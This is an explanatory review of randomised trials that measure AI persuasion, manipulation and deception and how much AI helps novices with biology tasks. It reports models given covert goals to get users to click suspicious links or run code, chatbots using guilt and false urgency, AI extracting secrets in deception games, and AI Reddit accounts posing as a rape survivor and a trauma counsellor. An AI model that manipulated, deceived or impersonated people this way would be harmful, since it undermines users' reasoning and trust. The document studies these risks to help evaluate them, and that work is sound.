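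Participants then give a baseline answer, such as how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, or which syrup they would buy. The baseline shows who already agreed with the AI's position. Adjusting for it also makes the result more precise, because most of the differences between people's final opinions existed before the trial began.

After the baseline, a program assigns each participant to a group at random. Those in the AI group have a conversation, which lasted two to ten turns in this study. Everyone then answers the baseline question again. Some trials add a decision that requires the participant to give something up, such as part of a payment.

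The effect is the difference between the groups' outcomes. Comparing answers before and after would not be enough, because people can change their answers for other reasons. Suppose the share of parents who choose the brand rises from 40% to 45% in a group that never saw the chatbot, perhaps because the questions made them think about brands. If the share rises from 40% to 55% in the chatbot group, the chatbot's effect is 10 points rather than 15.

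The size of the effect also depends on what the comparison group does. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points compared with no persuasive conversation, but by only 3.6 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model. The first figure is more useful for judging how far AI can move opinion, and the second for judging what conversation adds.

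Participants who leave after assignment can bias the comparison between groups. If parents who dislike the sales pitch leave, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group would have been. In the *Science* study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, with some evidence that the rate differed between groups. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and their main results held.

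A trial ends with a debriefing, in which the researchers explain anything they concealed and correct any false information.

### How many people a trial needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, each group needs roughly this many people:

n ≈ 16p(1-p)/d²

Here p is the share who would say yes without the AI, and d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. If half of parents would choose the brand anyway and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 percentage points, each group needs 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,600 people, or 3,200 in total. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

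The number 16 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. To pass that threshold, the measured difference must be at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass it in 80% of trials, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result, because both groups contribute random error, gives about 16. The published guidelines for AI trials set a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which raises the number to about 27.

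For ratings on a scale, the variance of the ratings replaces p(1-p). If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 × 25² / 5² = 400 people per group. Adjusting for a baseline rating can greatly reduce this number. If the baseline and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and 144 people per group are enough.

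### Three kinds of influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation gets around the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

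The chatbot could use any of these to sell the branded syrup. If it truthfully tells a parent that the brand tastes better and a child is less likely to spit it out, it is using rational persuasion. If it says that caring parents don't take chances with cheap medicine, it is manipulating the parent through guilt. If its instructions state that the two syrups are equally strong but it tells the parent that the generic is weaker, it is deceiving them.

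Counting the parents who chose the brand doesn't distinguish between these, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, and examine the conversations separately for manipulation. They also distinguish two harms of manipulation. Process harm is the undermining of a person's reasoning, which occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

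The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides influence differently. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about the institute's research, treats deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking (encouraging people to treat an AI as a social partner) as separate abilities that often work together. An AI might build rapport with someone, then use what it has learned to persuade them. Both schemes require deception to be deliberate, so a model that gets a statistic wrong may be unreliable rather than deceptive.

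### Early tests on Gemini 1.0

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on recruited participants. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Riviere, Pathak and colleagues repeated four of the tests on a newer model and published the results alongside those for Gemini 1.0.

In Charm Offensive, the participant and the model played old friends catching up. In Hidden Agenda, participants thought they were using a chatbot that would help them learn, but the model had a secret goal, such as getting them to click a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, the model argued for the right or the wrong answer to a simple factual question, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first.

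| Test | Result measured | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charm Offensive | Felt a personal connection | 65% | 69% | – |
| Hidden Agenda | Clicked the link | 43% | 18% | – |
| Hidden Agenda | Looked up an email address | 4% | 18% | – |
| Hidden Agenda | Ran unreadable code in their browser | 4% | 14% | – |
| Web of Lies | Average shift towards the right answer | 22 points | 21 points | 20 points |
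| Web of Lies | Average shift towards the wrong answer | 9 points | 1 point | 23 points |

The fourth test, Money Talks, gave participants a £20 bonus and had the model ask them to donate some of it to charity. Average donations ranged from £2.61 to £4.10 across the groups, and no model raised significantly more than simply asking people how much they wanted to give. A model could therefore make a good impression on people without getting them to donate more.

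Charm Offensive and Web of Lies had small samples of 100 people each. By the rule above, a trial with 100 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more when p is near one half, so the gap between 65% and 69% is little evidence of a real difference. The Hidden Agenda figures compare models with one another, not with a group that saw the link without any persuasion. Riviere and colleagues suspect that people complied partly because they trusted a study on Prolific. Web of Lies also encouraged trust by presenting the AI as a helpful tutor, according to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which reuses its transcripts.

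The models were about as good as people at arguing for the truth and much worse at arguing for a falsehood. They may have been bad at lying, or their training may have made them reluctant to lie. The difference matters for safety because further training can remove reluctance, just as it removes refusals.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The *Science* study was large enough to compare causes of persuasiveness. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 people talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its persuasive strategy and whether it had personal information about the participant. They also used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

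| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | +1.6 points | Higher if later training is the same; mixed among leading models |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion reward model (open models) | +2.3 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
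| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 points | For the March GPT-4o, 62% accurate, against 78% with other prompts |
| Personalisation | +0.4 points | – |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the researchers attribute the 3.5-point gap to post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The gap is larger than the gain they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. A developer's restrictions on its largest models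 might therefore do little to stop a determined group from building a persuasive one.

Personalisation had a smaller effect than many people had feared, and the study needed a very large sample to detect it. With the standard deviation and correlation assumed earlier, detecting a 0.43-point effect would take about 19,500 people in each group.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims and tended to be less accurate. The conditions predicted to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16%. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive, so these results don't show that falsehoods persuade better. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to supply many facts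 may run out of reliable ones.

A year later, much the same team tested this explanation further in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with people including elite debaters, who had prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most, though the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

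### The deception games

AISI studied deception with a different kind of trial, because arguing openly for a political position does not require deception. Gausen describes social deduction games with 16,000 participants, in which players try to work out who or what the others are. Each participant had a secret and earned money by not sharing it if their conversation partner was an AI. Gausen reports that AI systems were better than people at extracting the secrets.

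The payment is useful in this design because it gave participants a reason to be suspicious of the AI. In most persuasion trials, participants lose nothing by agreeing with it. To get the secret, the AI would usually have to pass for a person, or at least leave the participant unsure whether it was one.

The result is harder to interpret than a change in opinion. Gausen defines deception as deliberately and strategically misinforming someone, but people can also give away a secret through carelessness, or because they enjoy the conversation and don't mind losing a small reward. An evaluator could separate deception from these other causes by asking each participant, before revealing the answer, whether they thought their partner was human. The talk gives no success rates for AI or human players, so it doesn't show how large the AI's advantage was.

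### Manipulation in three domains and three countries

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) and how often people change their minds (efficacy). Their nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India) and covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants rated their initial view from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The control group read one-sided arguments on cards. The other two groups talked to the model for at least five exchanges, while it secretly tried to move them towards a chosen position. In the explicit steering group, the model was instructed to use particular manipulative techniques. In the non-explicit steering group, it had the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was not supposed to deceive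 anyone or invent information.

The researchers then counted two kinds of belief change. A belief had strengthened if the participant started on the model's side and moved further that way, for example from 60 to 90. It had flipped if they started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. The researchers also let participants act on their views. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180. In finance and health, they could ask to see an adviser. Finance participants could also stake a smaller bonus on the investment plan they had chosen, and health participants could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

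The table shows the significant differences, combining the three countries.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Both AI groups above cards | Explicit above non-explicit, both above cards | Non-explicit below cards |
| Belief flipped | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | Explicit above both other groups |
| Petition or request for advice | Both AI groups above cards | None | None |
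| Money | None | Both AI groups above cards | None |

The model had the least effect in health, possibly because the cards it was compared against, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing in that domain. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health. More convincing cards and a less persuasive model would both reduce the measured effect, and this trial can't separate the two explanations.

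To measure propensity, the researchers had another model check every reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. Explicit steering produced at least one technique in 30.3% of replies, and non-explicit steering in 8.8%. Despite this gap, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes in public policy.

Sample size may be part of the explanation. If the 10,101 participants were evenly divided, each group had about 1,100 people per domain, and each measure of belief change used only some of them. If a measure used half of them, the rule above gives a detectable difference of about 8 points, so the study could have detected a large advantage for explicit steering but could easily have missed one of 3 or 4 points.

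Results also varied by technique. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, because the experiment randomised how the model was steered but not which techniques it used. For example, the model may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting.

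To estimate how many people a model would affect, evaluators need to measure both how often it attempts manipulation (its propensity) and how often those attempts succeed. Suppose one model attempts manipulation in 30% of conversations and succeeds in 2% of those, while another attempts it in 10% and succeeds in 10% of those. The second model manipulates 10 people per 1,000, compared with 6 for the first, so a developer who measured only propensity would release the more harmful model.

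The model still had a covert goal in the condition that produced the 8.8% rate, and most companies don't give their chatbots one, so that figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Estimating propensity without real people is also unreliable, because conversations with simulated users produced higher rates.

### How far the results carry over

The participants are people who sign up for paid online studies, and most of the evidence comes from Britain and the United States. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions and donate, but the conversations strengthened their policy views less often. Results from British participants are therefore a poor guide to how people elsewhere will respond.

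Participants in trials also give an AI more attention than people normally would. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) kept participants on the page for at least 30 seconds. Its chatbot conversations could last up to 500 seconds, while the videos of human advocates lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so any advantage for the chatbot could come partly from having more time. The *Science* study required only two turns and people stayed for an average of seven, which suggests they were interested, but they had already set aside time for a study. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only one person in 50 would choose to have it, the average effect on the population is 0.2 points.

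People ask chatbots about politics without being paid to. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that 13% of eligible UK voters used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. But when AISI studied people looking up political issues, chatbots increased accurate beliefs and reduced false ones by almost the same amount as internet search. A model that is very persuasive when instructed to persuade can still have little persuasive effect in everyday use.

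Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, which is called a demand effect. Someone who rates a policy, hears ten minutes of arguments for it and then sees the same question again can easily guess what the study is about. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the comparison group, which didn't hear the arguments, has no similar hint. Researchers can disguise the purpose, as Akbulut and colleagues did by telling some participants that they were testing an investment platform. They can also ask for a decision that costs money, or repeat the question long after the study, when participants have less reason to please the researchers.

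The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues did both. In one of its experiments, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. This is a much better result for AI than in Money Talks, although the models were two years newer and the bonus was a twentieth of the size. Results like these are hard to extend to larger stakes, because a person who gives away part of a small bonus might be far more careful with their savings.

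The effects on opinion faded but did not disappear. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the researchers contacted 2,782 people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team argues that a desire to please researchers would not last that long, and the remaining 1.9 points are good evidence that some people really changed their minds. They are weaker evidence about the other 11 points, which could have been real changes of opinion that faded or insincere, polite answers. The effect on donations was gone when the researchers offered people a new choice about 4.5 months later.

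A trial limited to a single conversation may underestimate what an AI could do by talking to someone every day. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI. They sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI and reported more trust in it than in the human partner, who had the same instructions. According to Gausen, people in AISI's month-long trial of 3,500 sought more companionship from the AI even as they enjoyed it less, a change that no single session could have revealed.

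### How ethics limits the evidence

A trial that tried to cheat people out of their savings would be more informative about fraud than one that used a £1 bonus, but it would be unethical. Researchers therefore measure small or pretend harms and extrapolate to serious, real ones. Akbulut and colleagues invented the supplements, investment funds and non-profits in their trials, and kept participants from leaving the browser window to search for them, which would have exposed the fiction. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, but a trial cannot ethically cause such harm. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study higher stakes, such as deeply held personal beliefs, and cautions that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict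 behaviour outside them.

Consent is also difficult. Participants who are told that a chatbot will try to manipulate them will be on their guard, but without that warning they haven't agreed to exactly what happens to them. Ethics boards sometimes allow concealment if the risk is low, the study needs it, and participants learn the truth afterwards.

*Who are you?* (2026) tested an AI built to impersonate a particular person in a guessing game, and an ethics board let the researchers hide its presence until the end of the session. A moderator watched each game live and could stop it if participants started to discuss personal details or the AI leaked another person's. The researchers first asked participants whether they had suspected an AI, then followed a script to tell them. The order matters because people who already know the answer tend to believe they suspected it all along. In *Love,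 Lies, and Language Models*, 20 of the 22 participants could pick out the AI partner once they knew there was one, but almost none of those who had voiced doubts earlier had concluded that it was an AI.

Debriefing can also affect the results of later surveys. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, so that nobody would leave believing in an invented supplement. The better a debriefing works, the less researchers can learn from a later survey about how long the original effect would have lasted. They could delay the debriefing until after the survey, but participants would then keep their false beliefs for longer.

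### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided most of the problems of artificial trials by running one without telling the participants. Over about four months, ending in early 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Some of the AI's comments used personal characteristics, such as age and political leaning, that another model had guessed from the poster's past posts.

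The setting was more realistic than a Prolific study can be, because the opinions were the participants' own, nobody paid them to read the replies, and they couldn't try to please researchers they didn't know about. The team reported in a draft paper that the AI's comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did. But the human comments came from whoever chose to reply, without random assignment, and those people had no particular incentive to persuade. A delta also records what someone says immediately after an argument and doesn't show whether the new opinion lasts.

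The people in the experiment had not consented to it. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-generated comments, but the accounts did not. Some claimed false identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, so people responded with sympathy or deference to invented experiences. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before it was posted, but readers still had no choice about taking part. Most members learned about the experiment from the forum's moderators, who made it public in April 2025.

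The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block the paper, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit said it would take legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university also disclosed that its ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules.

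The secrecy removed demand effects but also consent, so the researchers could not have asked for consent without losing some realism. They could have accepted that loss. A forum could ask its members to volunteer for a study in which, at some point over several months, an AI might reply to them without saying so. Volunteers would be more suspicious than ordinary members, and probably more interested in AI, but they would be discussing their own opinions in their usual surroundings. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had instead tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That protects the members completely, but they never see the AI's arguments, so someone else has to judge whether those arguments would have changed their minds.

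## Trials of what people can do with AI assistance

Uplift trials measure how well people perform with an AI's help on tasks such as calculating a dose of medicine or finding a bug in a program, whereas persuasion trials measure an AI's effect on people's beliefs and choices. Researchers use uplift trials to estimate benefits, such as faster scientific work, and dangers, such as an untrained person learning to make a weapon.

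### Uplift over what, and for whom

Uplift is a difference between two groups:

uplift = average result with the AI - average result with the alternative

Suppose researchers ask parents to work out a child's dose of paracetamol. Without help, 40% get it right, compared with 60% using internet search, 70% using last year's chatbot and 75% using the new one. The new chatbot's uplift is 35 percentage points over no help, 15 over search and 5 over the older chatbot. A health agency needs the comparison with search if families would otherwise search the web. A developer who wants to know how much a new model adds to an existing danger needs the comparison with the older chatbot.

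A trial's result also depends on who takes part. If pharmacists already get 98% of doses right, a chatbot can raise their score by at most 2 percentage points.

Uplift can be negative, as it was in a randomised trial with 2,379 students at a large US university. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. Students also took much less part in the course's online activities. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) contrasts these findings with tentative evidence from a study of middle-school pupils that a little maths practice with AI may help those who are struggling. Both the tools and the students differed, so the contrast can't show which mattered more. Grades also measure something different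 from assisted work, since a student can hand in better homework with a tutor's help and still learn less.

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, while the UK AI Security Institute uses the word for help given to people with harmful aims. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) applies it to changes in a model's benchmark scores, without human participants.

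Some trials compare each participant's work with and without AI, so that differences in skill between people don't obscure the effect. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 programmers each did one task with the coding assistant Copilot and another without it. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot, so that practice and tiredness would affect both conditions equally. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial in which five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 scientific papers. Each researcher worked on ten papers, five with an AI agent and five by hand, and every paper was attempted at least once each way.

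A trial needs fewer people if each person works both with and without AI, but this design works badly if the first task teaches skills that help with the second. For example, someone who has spent weeks learning laboratory work with an AI is no longer a novice when tested without one.

### Biology novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial of this kind used separate groups. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that together model the creation of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Safety officers supervised the participants, who used low-risk materials.

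One trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions, with no technical instruction from staff. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

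The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group managed this, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also published the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
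| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059, and the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (P = 0.025). But this analysis excludes people based on their attendance after they were assigned to a group, so the groups may no longer be comparable. The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only a benefit from AI, which makes it easier for a benefit to reach significance.

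Results on intermediate steps suggest that AI gave a modest advantage. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not independent evidence, because only people who finish one step can go on to the next, so an early lead can carry through a whole task. After the main analysis, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no benefit.

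### Why a rare outcome is hard to compare

The whole trial had only nine successes, so one or two lucky people could change which group came out ahead. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8% instead of 5.2%, higher than the internet group's. For the main outcome, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

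The sample-size rule for persuasion trials applies here too. To detect a rise from 6% to 12%, with an average rate of 9%, each group needs about

16 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.06² = 364 people

The trial had about 76 people in each group. By the same rule, it could reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6% only if it reached about 23%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%.

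The researchers had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. At those rates, 75 people per group would have been enough. Outside forecasters were too optimistic as well, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known:

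| Median forecast | Internet alone | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists may have underestimated how hard their work is for a beginner. The next team can use the internet group's low success rate to plan a large enough trial.

When the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems reasonable, because the trial is good evidence against the large benefit many of them expected but can't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

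### Large gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on written and programming tasks. Participants answered questions from eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds.

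On one virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had "ample time", in the paper's words, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using AI. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some participants rejected good answers. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The researchers credit the back-and-forth between person and model. However,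 a few participants had found some of the questions online, which may explain part of the advantage.

On one long task, AI gave no measurable benefit. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, so the internet group already had the most useful source. The measured benefit of AI depends on what the comparison group has, and a model that is good at finding information adds little for people who already have it. Part of the instructions was missing by mistake, which makes this result less reliable.

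Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. Another 47, with science backgrounds and programming experience, did the longer tasks, usually one each. Because the ten novices each answered many questions, the results are good evidence about how AI affected them, but much weaker evidence about novices in general.

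### Why the two trials gave such different results

Participants in both trials could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so stronger models do not explain the difference in results, but the trials differed in almost every other way.

On a written test, a participant can submit the model's answer. About 80% of the novices with AI in the computer-based trial reported getting direct answers to key questions. In a laboratory, a person also has to follow the advice, notice when something looks wrong and recover from mistakes. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

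The trials also measured success differently. The computer-based trial gave credit for each correct answer, while the main outcome in the laboratory trial required success at three difficult tasks. Even if an AI helps people with many steps, that outcome may not change if they still get stuck on one.

Skill with AI may also have mattered. Some participants in the computer-based trial had experience testing language models or writing prompts. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could examine photographs of their work. But heavier users of AI did no better at cell culture, so using it more doesn't seem to have been enough.

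Novices who failed with AI assistance may have lacked the necessary knowledge as well as manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (November 2026) studied the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had credited 56 people with requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and the notebooks show that only 29 people used a suitable combination and method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 41% succeeded.

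Many people had therefore gone wrong at a step that required only a computer and on which the models often gave bad advice. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. The 5.2% success rate is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with current models.

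Computer-based trials don't always find a large uplift either. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Both studies used earlier models, and a written plan is harder to get right than a multiple-choice question.

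### Novices or experts

Biosecurity researchers disagree about whom these trials should recruit. Some favor novices because there are far more of them, so most of the few people who might want to cause mass harm will lack training. Others favor experts because they can ask better questions and spot bad advice, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do. If regulators wait for novices to succeed in a trial, they may act too late.

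The disagreement depends partly on numbers that nobody knows. For example, 300 novices and one expert might all want to cause harm. If AI raised each novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points and the expert's by 20 points, the expected number of successes would rise by 0.3 among the novices and by 0.2 for the expert. Small changes in these assumptions would make the expert's increase larger than the novices'. No trial could measure the novices' gain directly, because detecting a rise of 0.1 points from 6% would take about 900,000 people per group.

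In an essay published by METR, a co-author of the laboratory trial explains that expert teams are harder to recruit for trials, and that success is harder to define when the work is new research rather than an established procedure. Trials with experts also need stricter oversight because the results could themselves be dangerous. Because experts vary widely in skill, comparing each expert with themselves is attractive, provided researchers can find two tasks of equal difficulty.

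Expert trials are more likely to give early warning of a danger, while novice trials estimate how far it has spread to people without training. A null result with novices does not show that a model is safe when experts use it.

### Problems that practitioners report

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings mostly reflect the experience of outside researchers.

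One problem is that the AI can change during the study. An interviewee described a model that could run code and install software when the team planned its experiment, but later began refusing more requests, even though its name stayed the same. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the result covers more than one version of the product. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, the AI group has in effect received two different treatments. In the laboratory trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The interviewees want developers to guarantee access to a fixed version throughout a study.

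Control groups may also use AI when they shouldn't. In a drug trial, people in the control group usually can't get the drug, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If the true uplift is 10 points and a fifth of the control group uses AI and gets the full benefit, the measured uplift falls to 8 points. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 56% more people.

The laboratory trial blocked AI tools on its computers and network, and in an exit survey only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using them occasionally. Excluding those four people didn't change the conclusions. Interviewees suggested separating the groups physically, monitoring use, and letting people admit to cheating at the end without penalty. Bonuses for success make participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but they give the control group a reason to cheat.

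Comparisons may be hard to interpret even when the control group follows the rules. Search engines now display AI-written answers, so researchers who want an "internet-only" group have to block a feature that most people have. Blocking it gives a clean estimate of what AI adds, but the baseline is a way of searching that is becoming less common. Paskov and colleagues recommend stating exactly which tools the AI replaces and choosing a comparison that suits the decision being made.

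An uplift trial measures the person and the model together, so participants' unequal skill with AI complicates the results. A beginner might gain little from a model today but much more from the same model after six months of practice. Researchers can test participants' skill beforehand and balance it between the groups. They can also train everyone, but the result then applies only to trained users. For safety decisions, interviewees want researchers to distinguish what people can do with a model now from what they might do once they learn to use it well.

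Participants also know whether they have an AI, and their expectations can affect how hard they try. Researchers can at least hide from graders which participants had one. Each trial tests only some of the ways to reach a goal, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on another. Security and commercial secrecy also make the results hard to judge, because a developer's report may omit whether participants had a day or a week. The interviewees suggest shared sets of tasks, and fuller reports for approved readers when publishing the details would be dangerous.

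### The 33 guidelines and the price of a strict threshold

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, contains 33 guidelines that address many of these concerns. Under these guidelines, researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, give both groups the same interface apart from the AI, and record how much each person uses it. They should also look for harms such as lost skills and over-reliance.

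The main analysis should compare people according to the group they were assigned to, even if some broke the rules. A second analysis can then estimate the effect of actually using the AI. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the control group cheated and everyone in the AI group used the AI, the researchers would divide the measured 8 points by the difference in use:

8 / (1.0 - 0.2) = 10 points

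This recovers the true uplift if the rule-breakers benefit as much as everyone else.

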